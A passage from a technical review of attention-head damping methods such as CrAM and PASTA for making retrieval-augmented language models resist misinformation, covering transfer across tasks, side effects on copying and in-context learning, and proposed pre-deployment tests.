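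The four tasks lack a control with ten random heads, or ten from the same layers. Kukreja and colleagues ran such controls only on the factual prompts, where they sometimes had a considerable effect. In Pythia, with a short irrelevant passage, masking twenty heads matched by layer and by attention to the passage raised the right answer's log probability by 0.015, compared with 0.032 for the intrusion heads. If matched heads did nearly half as well as the selected heads on arithmetic, the gain there would be much weaker evidence that the choice of heads matters.

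### How stable the ranking is

It would make sense for the effect to carry over if the same heads were selected on different tasks. Kukreja and colleagues recomputed the intrusion score on each of the four tasks and on a fifth, identifying who received an object in a short story. They compared each new set of ten heads with the ten from factual recall. All ten heads matched in fifteen of the twenty comparisons (five tasks in four models), and nine matched in the other five. Two random sets of ten would usually share none.

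Yet when they resampled the factual prompts, the top-twenty lists shared only about 13 heads in Pythia and 16 in Llama. These counts correspond to averages of 0.49 and 0.67 on the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

How can the heads change more when the task stays the same than when it changes?

The two figures cover different parts of the ranking. Suppose the first ten heads score between 0.9 and 0.3, while heads 15 to 25 all score about 0.1. A new sample of prompts would reorder the heads around rank 20 without displacing any of the first ten. The resampling results fit this pattern, since 10 to 14 of the twenty heads, depending on the model, appeared in at least 80% of the new lists.

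A third statistic, the rank correlation between halves of the factual data, was 0.97 to 0.99. This correlation covers all of the thousand or so heads in the model, so it barely changes when a head falls from rank 18 to rank 24 and drops out of the top twenty.

So the numbers can all be right, though the agreement across tasks is surprisingly exact. In Pythia, only ten heads passed the 80% mark under resampling, yet selecting heads on each of the other five tasks gave the same ten as factual recall.

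The overlap may come from how the heads are scored. A head ranks high if it attends to added text and its support for the answer falls. A head with broad attention and large writes will tend to do both on any task, whatever its function. The same heads could therefore top every list without causing the same kind of harm on every task. Pythia's ten heads matched perfectly on PubMedQA, yet masking them there lowered performance by 9 points in one condition, so a match doesn't guarantee that masking will help.

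### PASTA on tasks it was not tuned for

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly than most whether the effect carries over to other tasks. For each of four tasks, they compared heads chosen using only the other three with heads chosen using all four. The tasks were producing an answer in JSON, a structured data format; replacing "he" and "she" with "they"; naming a person's occupation from a biography; and preferring a new fact to an old one. The table gives their results as percentages.

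| Measure | LLaMA-7B, no steering | Heads from other tasks | Heads from all tasks | GPT-J, no steering | Heads from other tasks | Heads from all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0 | 88.2 | 96.6 | 28.8 | 46.7 | 91.5 |
| Right answer in the JSON | 54.9 | 49.1 | 85.1 | 25.1 | 34.7 | 18.6 |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8 | 83.7 | 96.4 | 39.9 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| Occupation | 87.4 | 93.5 | 95.3 | 72.8 | 80.8 | 95.0 |
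| New fact preferred | 58.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 42.1 | 99.5 | 98.6 |

Most of the benefit carried over to tasks that were not used to select the heads. LLaMA-7B's overall average score was 67.3 without steering, 85.9 with heads selected on other tasks and 95.5 with heads selected on all tasks, so heads from other tasks gave about two-thirds of the gain. For GPT-J, the scores were 45.0, 77.8 and 85.2, so they gave about four-fifths.

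In the exception, LLaMA-7B steered with heads from other tasks produced valid JSON much more often than with no steering, but put the right answer in it less often. The steering strengthened the instruction to use JSON at the expense of the biography that contained the answer. On a new task, a damping method could similarly suppress some of the evidence along with the false text. GPT-J did even worse at giving the right answer with heads chosen on all the tasks, so including a task in the search doesn't guarantee that the method will avoid this problem.

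The task in the last row is the closest to damping. Each prompt gives an old fact and then a new one, such as that Kevin Garnett was previously a basketball player but is currently a baseball player. In the chosen heads, PASTA multiplies attention to everything except the new fact by 0.01, then rescales the result. Heads chosen using the other tasks worked almost perfectly, including on reworded questions, where LLaMA-7B's score rose from 52.0% to 99.0%.

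This is an encouraging sign that the effect carries over to new wording, but it may reveal little about the heads. Many sets of heads might give the same result once an edit hides the rival fact and boosts the preferred one a hundredfold relative to the rest. The head rankings also seem to agree only moderately across tasks. For LLaMA-7B, Zhang and colleagues kept the heads that ranked in the top 300, 400 or 500 on every task, which left 25, 53 and 86 heads respectively. If the four rankings of the 1,024 heads were unrelated, about 8, 24 and 58 would remain.

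AutoPASTA, a later version of the method, reduces the compute needed for the search by first finding the six best layers and then testing only the heads in them. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) reports that the heads found this way also work across tasks.

The strength of the edit may need adjusting even when suitable heads are available. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) retested PASTA with 10 or 11 search examples per benchmark, compared with up to 1,000 per task in the original. The recommended multiplier of 0.01 worsened results on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and 0.1 worked better. The smaller search could also have selected worse heads, so the multiplier may not be the only cause.

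### Which kinds of head recur

Studies of other behaviour suggest that some kinds of attention head recur across datasets much more than others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that help a model recognise a task from heads that help it learn the task from examples in the prompt. The recognition heads and induction heads were largely the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied substantially.

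The same study removed the top 3% of recognition heads, chosen on the film-review dataset SST-2, and measured the change in accuracy on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to near zero on three of the datasets and by less on two others. The effect was weaker in two Qwen models, and Yi-34B lost accuracy on a different selection of datasets. Removing heads chosen on one dataset can therefore affect accuracy on others, but quite unevenly.

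Training can produce a similar mixture of general and task-specific heads. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) adjusts the strength of each head to improve text classification. Two heads in layer 15 gained strength on every dataset, and switching them off lowered average accuracy across four datasets from 70.7% to 66.8%. But most adjusted heads changed for only one dataset, including one that changed only for detecting phishing web addresses.

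Attention heads that repeat words from the prompt seem to be among the more general ones. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) trained a separate set of switches for each of 16 relations, such as a city and its country, and then collected the heads that were switched off for at least 8 of them. These shared heads made up 2–4% of each model's total, and turning them off reduced repetition of a sentence from the prompt without hurting performance. However, the shared set draws on all 16 relations, so this result does not show whether heads chosen on some relations also work on others.

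If CrAM mostly selects general copying heads, these results give reason to expect that it will carry over fairly well to any false text that states a wrong answer outright. There is less reason to expect this for text that misleads by omission or describes the answer indirectly, because the wrong answer may never appear in it as a word to copy.

### Other layouts and other versions of a model

Kukreja and colleagues also moved the irrelevant text from before the question to the middle of it or after it. The fall in the right answer's logit stayed within the uncertainty range of the original layout, and the intrusion heads still attended to the text in its new position. The damage persisted when the text concerned another country's geography or a different fact about the same country. It increased as the text grew from 1 token to about 50, but did not increase further up to 300 tokens.

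These checks show that the problem persists across layouts, but they do not measure how much masking helps in each one. The benefit could differ even if the damage is the same.

Fine-tuning a model changes which heads the search selects more than changing the task appeared to. When Kukreja and colleagues repeated the search on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets of ten heads had six in common (a Jaccard index of 0.43). Masking twenty heads raised the right answer's logit by about 0.15 in the base model, but in the tuned version by only 0.035 with a short passage and 0.048 with a long one. The researchers note that such comparisons do not show that heads chosen in the base model and kept fixed would work in the tuned one. Repeating the search after each update seems safer, and it takes little compute.

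It is also unknown whether the effect holds in larger models. For models of 32 to 72 billion parameters, the published results use a different edit, which replaces the whole running vector at the last position with its value from a prompt without the irrelevant text. That edit needs the clean prompt in advance, so its success is little evidence that damping a few heads would work. Larger models may also have less copying to remove, since Liu and Chu found across four model families that the tendency to repeat a sentence from the prompt gradually weakens as models grow.

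### A stress test of what heads do

A head can matter on one prompt without carrying anything that would have the same effect on another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined this possibility in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked for arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates or times.

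Quirke looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one kind of prompt more than on the others, then checked whether a simple classifier could identify the task from their outputs. In a third test, Quirke restored a removed head's output on the same prompt. In the last and hardest test, Quirke moved the output into a prompt that asked for a different operation. If the head represents "add", moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model more likely to add.

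Removing one set of heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log probability of the right answer to questions about clock times by 1.875. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage. Moving that output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as probable. In the control, moving the output from another subtraction prompt raised the same answer's log probability by 1.338, so the head was carrying something broader than the operation.

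None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way passed. The full test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, with 25 questions per type. The method did detect a known task signal when the prompt left the task open. Success rose from 27% to 80% in that case, but the same signal had no effect when the prompt included an explicit instruction to do the opposite. The test could therefore miss a usable signal in a head.

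Damping may still work on new prompts despite this result, because Quirke moved outputs between prompts, whereas damping blocks a head from attending to part of the prompt it is already processing. Damping can work even if the head has no representation of "misinformation" that transfers between prompts, as long as the head keeps attending to the false text and passing on something harmful. The test does give a reason for caution about evidence from calibration. CrAM's search shows that a head matters on the prompts used for calibration, which is close to Quirke's first test, and a result on new prompts is hard to interpret without a matched control.

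### An experiment that would decide the matter

The missing test would choose heads on one kind of misinformation and use them on others. An experimenter could run CrAM's search on generated news items, then keep the heads, their number and the rule for turning credibility scores into attention unchanged for the other kinds. Ideal credibility labels would prevent the rater's errors from affecting the result. The false documents should not name the right answer, because documents that did so helped CrAM in the original test.

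The health questions used in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) would make a good test bed. They come with human-written web documents, which expert assessors labelled as helpful, harmful or neutral, and with false documents that language models made by reversing claims, adding subtle inaccuracies or inserting misleading evidence. Each question has a neutral version, one that presupposes the right answer and one that presupposes the wrong answer, so the test could also show whether the effect depends on wording. Models were misled less when helpful evidence was present, so some prompts should contain only false documents to produce enough errors for damping to correct.

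Each new style of text needs several comparisons on the same questions:

- the frozen heads;
- heads chosen afresh on separate questions with the new style of text;
- many random sets of the same size;
- many random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

If $A$ is accuracy, the share of the benefit of choosing heads that carries over is

$$T = \frac{A_{\text{frozen}} - A_{\text{matched}}}{A_{\text{fresh}} - A_{\text{matched}}}$$

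where "matched" is the average of the layer-matched sets. Some invented results show how to read it.

| No edit | Matched random heads | Frozen heads | Fresh heads | $T$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | 44 | 46 | 75% | Most of the benefit of the search carries over |
| 30 | 38 | 37 | 46 | −13% | The chosen heads suit only the original style |
| 30 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 100% | The edit carries over, but the choice of heads hardly matters |

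In the last case $T$ is almost meaningless, because dividing by a difference of one point magnifies any noise. This case is also likely at the set sizes CrAM seems to use, because a random set that large would contain most of the chosen heads. The experiment should therefore repeat the comparison with smaller sets of perhaps 10, 50 and 100 heads, where a random set would share fewer heads with the chosen one.

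The test also needs enough questions. If two equally good sets of heads give different results on 10 of 100 questions, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points between their scores. The health collections may therefore be too small to separate good head sets from slightly better ones. It would help to add a larger set of trivia questions, with false documents rewritten in several styles. Using the same questions in every style would also show whether a drop comes from the style of the text or from harder questions.

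## What damping does to ordinary copying

Damping can do harm even if the chosen heads work on every kind of false text, because the same heads probably also copy text that the user needs. It has three possible costs:

- Lost use of the damped span. A true document gets a poor score, and the chosen heads stop passing on what it contains.
- Lost use of other text. The score is right, but the edit changes how the model reads the question and the good documents.
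- Changed behaviour when nothing is unreliable. Every document is sound, and the edit still alters the answer.

CrAM's main results are little help in measuring these harms. With ideal labels, no Wikipedia passage ever gets the lowest score, and every prompt contains a false item, so the results combine any damage to other text with a much larger benefit.

### Text with a weight of one

Text outside the documents has a score of 1, so multiplying by the scores doesn't change the attention weights on the instructions and the question. If one document is fully masked and everything else scores 1, the rescaling then raises these weights by a factor of $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the head's share of attention on that document before masking.

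Kukreja and colleagues measured how much attention a short irrelevant passage received from the last position in the twenty intrusion heads they edited. On average, it received about 9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 10% in Mistral, 14% in Pythia, 23% in Qwen and 25% in GPT-2 XL, so masking the passage would raise the other weights by 10% to 33%. Part of that increase probably has no effect on the answer, because these heads also attend to the marker at the start of the prompt, which usually carries little content.

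The edit doesn't affect how the model processes text before the low-scoring document, provided that text has a score of 1, because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. It does affect how the model processes later documents, because their tokens attend to everything before them with rescaled weights. The order of the documents should therefore affect how much credible text the edit disturbs.

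Anyone reusing the published code should check that a credibility score of 1 leaves attention unchanged. Deng and colleagues say their code changes a mask that the transformers software library multiplies by the attention scores. That library's standard attention code adds the mask instead, so the neutral value there is 0, and a credibility score of 0 has to be converted to a very large negative number.

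### When the masked passage was useful

Kukreja and colleagues measured the first drawback by placing a sentence with the right answer before the question and masking that sentence in selected heads. They report some results as changes in the right answer's logit and others as changes in the natural log of its probability. These can differ because an edit that lowers every candidate's logit by 0.1 lowers the right answer's logit but leaves its probability unchanged.

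One test masked the added text in eight copying heads per model. The table gives the change in the right answer's logit.

| Model | Useful passage | Irrelevant passage | Both passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.068 | 0.000 | −0.035 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.075 | +0.010 | −0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.133 | −0.011 | −0.145 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.003 | +0.105 | −0.072 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.026 | −0.002 | −0.026 |

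In four of the five models, masking these heads hurt when the passage was useful and barely helped when it was irrelevant. A useful passage raised the right answer's logit by 0.50 to 0.96 on average, so the mask removed very roughly 4% to 15% of that benefit in those four. Masking hurt the fifth model, Pythia, only when both kinds of passage were present, so testing each kind on its own would have missed the loss.

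Switching the eight heads off altogether was worse. When the passage was useful, this lowered the logit by 0.10 to 0.28 in every model except GPT-2 XL, where the logit rose by 0.034.

Kukreja and colleagues recommend a mask that leaves out retrieval heads. In this test, they excluded the forty heads with the highest retrieval scores, then masked twenty heads with high intrusion scores. For comparison, they masked the 14 to 17 heads per model that were in the top twenty for retrieval but not for intrusion. The middle columns give the change in the right answer's log probability with a useful passage.

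| Model | Intrusion heads, retrieval heads excluded | Retrieval-only heads | Break-even share of useful passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.024 | −0.172 | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.008 | −0.089 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.021 | −0.155 | 9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.007 | −0.075 | 82% |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.012 | −0.189 | 87% |

Masking the intrusion heads made the right answer 0.7% to 2.4% less probable, compared with 7% to 17% for the retrieval-only heads. This is good evidence that the exclusion works, at least on prompts like these.

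The last column compares this loss with the mask's gain on short irrelevant passages. The break-even share is the fraction of passages marked suspect by a rater that could be useful before the mask's losses on them cancel its gains on the irrelevant ones. The figures for Llama and Qwen are mostly noise because their gains were too small to distinguish from zero. In Mistral, masking would still help on average if half of the suspect passages were useful.

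The results are less favourable with a less strict exclusion. When Kukreja and colleagues removed only the top twenty retrieval heads from the intrusion list, masking the remaining heads in Pythia lowered the right answer's logit by 0.108, compared with 0.068 for masking its retrieval-only heads. In the other four models, masking the retrieval-only heads lowered the logit more, by between 0.276 and 0.494. Pythia's very small loss in the table above may therefore depend on the wider exclusion, although the change of unit could also contribute.

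These questions are also easy. They cover facts such as Germany's capital, which the models presumably learned in training, so a model can often answer without the passage. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, masking the top twenty intrusion heads with no exclusions raised the right answer's logit by 0.161 when the passage was useful. A drop would be expected, because those twenty include retrieval heads. A likely explanation is that the mask increased the heads' attention to the question, and the model could answer from the question alone.

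A passage containing yesterday's exchange rate would be a much harder test, because the number can reach the answer only through attention heads. Damping may cause larger losses there than the small ones above.

A broader intervention restored the clean outputs of all heads in the middle third of the layers. It undid much of the damage from irrelevant text in four of the five models, but it also removed 33% to 87% of a useful passage's benefit, depending on the model.

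### Two passages and the boundary between them

Because real prompts mix good and bad text, Kukreja and colleagues also tested prompts with an irrelevant passage, then a useful one, then the question. Masking both passages in the twenty intrusion heads lowered the log probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They compared this with masking only the irrelevant passage, which requires knowing exactly where that passage ends.

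In an invented example where the boundary is wrong, a head gives 0.30 of its attention to a false document, including 0.10 to that document's last sentence. It gives 0.20 to a good document and 0.50 to everything else.

| Masked text | False document | Good document | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The false document exactly | 0 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All but its last sentence | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
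| Both documents | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the mask stops one sentence early, the attention weight on the sentence it misses rises from 0.10 to 0.125. If that sentence names the wrong answer, the edit strengthens the false claim in this head. If the mask runs too far, it also damps the head's attention to the good document.

Such errors are easy to make. Many retrieval systems cut documents into overlapping pieces, so the same false sentence can appear in two pieces with different scores. A good article may also quote the false claim to correct it, and the quoted claim keeps the article's score.

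### Prompts with nothing unreliable

The CrAM repository has a folder, separate from those for ideal and GPT scores, that Deng and colleagues describe as containing results without misinformation. The corresponding rows in the paper cover the model with no documents and ordinary RAG with four Wikipedia passages. These rows show the accuracy that CrAM is meant to restore, but not how CrAM affects a prompt without misinformation. With ideal labels, CrAM's formula is undefined on such a prompt.

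In the best available measurement, the rerun by Quan and colleagues, CrAM lowered accuracy on clean prompts by an average of 1.7 to 4.0 points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often prompts contain false documents. In a separate study using GPT ratings, CrAM gained 12.6 to 28.2 points when one of five documents was false. Based on these two ranges, CrAM would break even if between 6% and 24% of prompts contained a false document. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models, prompts and probably scores.

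A system with mostly clean prompts could avoid much of the loss by applying the edit only when the lowest raw score falls below a fixed level. Min-max normalisation would then never mask the weakest of four good passages. However, a lenient rater could score a false document above that level and leave it undamped.

Masking intrusion heads can also change answers that were already correct. On HotpotQA, adding two paragraphs did not hurt Qwen's accuracy (74%, compared with 72% without them), but masking ten heads then lowered it to 69%. The extra paragraphs did hurt Mistral's accuracy, and masking raised it from 62% to 67%. These differences are small, and the masked runs may have used a different number of questions.

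Studies that switch heads off permanently report fairly mild side effects. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu et al., 2025) set the outputs of 36 entrainment heads to zero and found that the model still answered questions in other domains correctly. When Liu and Chu switched off their shared heads, their measure of sentence repetition fell from 2.02 to 1.11, while accuracy barely changed. Switching off the same number of random heads left the repetition measure at 2.01. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng, 2026) reports that intervening on a shared set of heads can reduce harmful copying while preserving ordinary fact completion and simple learning from examples.

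These results are encouraging, but tests of stored knowledge are weak evidence about copying, because a model can name the capital of France without being able to quote a sentence.

### Requests about the document itself

A credibility score estimates whether a document is true, but sometimes the user wants to know what a document says, true or not. Suppose someone provides the false article about Google and the iPhone, along with better sources, and asks the model to quote it, summarise its claim, translate it, name its author or refute it. Each task requires the model to read the article accurately, but a correct low score causes CrAM to damp attention to it.

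No study seems to have tested these requests under damping. The table lists the nearest measurements separately from what they suggest about damping. The measurements all come from experiments that switch heads off or blank out words.

| Request | Nearest measurement | Inferred effect of damping |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the article | Removing verbatim copying heads led to paraphrase | Wrong words inside quotation marks |
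| Summarise its claim | Contrasting with a model without retrieval heads improved factual consistency | A vague summary, or one that mixes in other documents |
| Translate it | Removing heads that copy meaning lowered word-translation accuracy | Omissions and substituted facts |
| Name its author | Removing retrieval heads damaged lookup of a single detail | A missing or invented name |
| Refute it | CrAM still used right answers named in damped false items | A rebuttal of a claim the article doesn't make |

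*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies two groups of copying heads. Token induction heads copy exact wording, and concept induction heads copy meaning. Removing the token heads from Llama-2-7B stopped it from copying nonsense text, though it could still copy English words. With 32 token heads removed, the model began to paraphrase sentences it was asked to copy, and it rewrote a piece of code in a different form with the same meaning. Removing the concept heads instead lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, without affecting verbatim copying.

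Paraphrasing a quotation is a serious error, and it can be hard to spot because the paraphrase reads well. The model might even correct the article by writing "Apple" where the article has "Google". It is more likely to get a serial number or an unusual surname wrong than an ordinary sentence, because it can't reconstruct them from meaning.

CrAM damps the author's name along with the rest of the document if the byline is part of the scored text. If the system instead writes "Article by Jane Smith" before the document and leaves that line unscored, the line keeps a score of 1, so CrAM does not damp it.

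Damping may impair refutation less than quotation, because the leaked answers in the test by Deng and colleagues show that some content from a damped document still reaches the output. But reproducing one familiar name is much easier than reproducing thirty words in the right order.

The evidence on summaries is indirect. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, deliberately switch off retrieval heads to produce a worse version of a model, then steer the original model away from that version's predictions:

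$$p(x_t) \propto \exp\left[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the contrast raised a measure of factual consistency in news summaries from 47.6 to 66.1. A gain this large suggests that the version without retrieval heads was less faithful to the articles.

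They also used NQ-Swap, a question set that replaces the right answer in each document with another name and counts the new name as correct. Their method raised accuracy on it from 60.6% to 66.1%. In a misinformation test, the same answers would count as failures. If an article says Google developed the iPhone, a model should repeat "Google" when the user asks what the article claims, but not when the user asks who developed the iPhone.

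The obvious remedy is to switch damping off when a request is about a document's content. "Summarise this article and tell me whether it is right" is harder to handle, because the model needs the article for the summary but needs protection from it when judging whether it is right. Stopping CrAM's edits halfway through the answer isn't enough, since they have already changed how the model processed the question and any later documents. The system would have to process the prompt again, or answer the two halves in separate runs. An edit at the last position is easier to switch on or off, because it doesn't change how the model processed the rest of the prompt.

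### Blocking induction heads

Models also use copying to learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested how much this depends on induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. The test used the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (1% is about ten heads in Llama-3-8B).

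They disabled the heads in two ways. One method replaced each head's output with its average output on ordinary text. The other left the head running but blocked its attention to the positions that an induction head would use, such as the labels of earlier examples. This blocking is nearly equivalent to damping with a score of 0.

In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to tell fruit-and-animal pairs from furniture-and-profession pairs. The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Random guessing would score 50%.

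| Model and task | No edit | 1% removed | 1% blocked | 1% random removed | 3% removed | 3% blocked | 3% random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

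Blocking attention in about ten heads lowered Llama's score on the letter task by 26 points, while removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 5. A small attention edit can therefore hurt performance substantially when the blocked text contains the examples.

In InternLM2, blocking the heads' attention pattern did more harm than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on this pattern. Rescaling could also explain the result, because a blocked head attends more to other positions and may output something misleading, whereas a removed head contributes only its average output. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids this problem by setting heads' outputs to zero without changing their attention weights.

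The effect also appeared on ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B had to separate subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of its heads cut that improvement by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. On film reviews, removing induction heads cut the improvement by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. Hate-speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

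These losses don't carry over directly to CrAM, which gives examples outside the scored documents a score of 1. The risk is greatest in systems that retrieve similar past cases and supply them as documents. If CrAM scores those cases, min-max normalisation will mask the lowest-rated one even when all of them are sound.

Sparing the induction heads may not solve the problem. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning mainly to function vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. The two groups share few heads, but function vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores, so some of the damage Crosbie and Shutova measured may come from them. Testing what the edited model can do is therefore safer than checking which kinds of head the edit includes.

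### Tests before deployment

An operator would need at least four tests, each run with the damping off, with it on, and with the same damping applied to random heads from the same layers. The first three tests should each be run with the needed text in a damped document and again with it in an undamped one, to show whether the model is less able to use the damped text, other text, or both.

1. Verbatim quotation. The prompts should ask for both ordinary sentences and random strings, and only an exact match should count. A model that can rebuild a familiar sentence from its meaning could pass without the random strings.
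2. In-context learning. Arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" prevent the model from guessing the task from the labels' meaning. The measure should be accuracy. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other kinds of head appeared to increase in-context learning on their measure, which tracks how prediction improves later in a text. A model that gets worse at ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to improve.
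3. Long-context lookup. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) provides a ready design, which hides "The magic word is" and a random identifier at a random depth in a long text, then asks for the word. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* reports that switching off 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, pushed every tested model's score on a similar task below 50. The errors were partial answers, inventions and details taken from the wrong place, and it is worth counting them separately.
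4. Accuracy with only reliable documents. This test should use the real rater's scores, because ideal labels would all be equal. It should include questions that the model can't answer from memory.

Detecting a small drop in accuracy requires a large test set. If damping changes whether the answer is right on 50 of 1,000 questions, chance alone can produce a difference of about 1.4 points in either direction, nearly as large as the smallest loss that Quan and colleagues measured on clean prompts.
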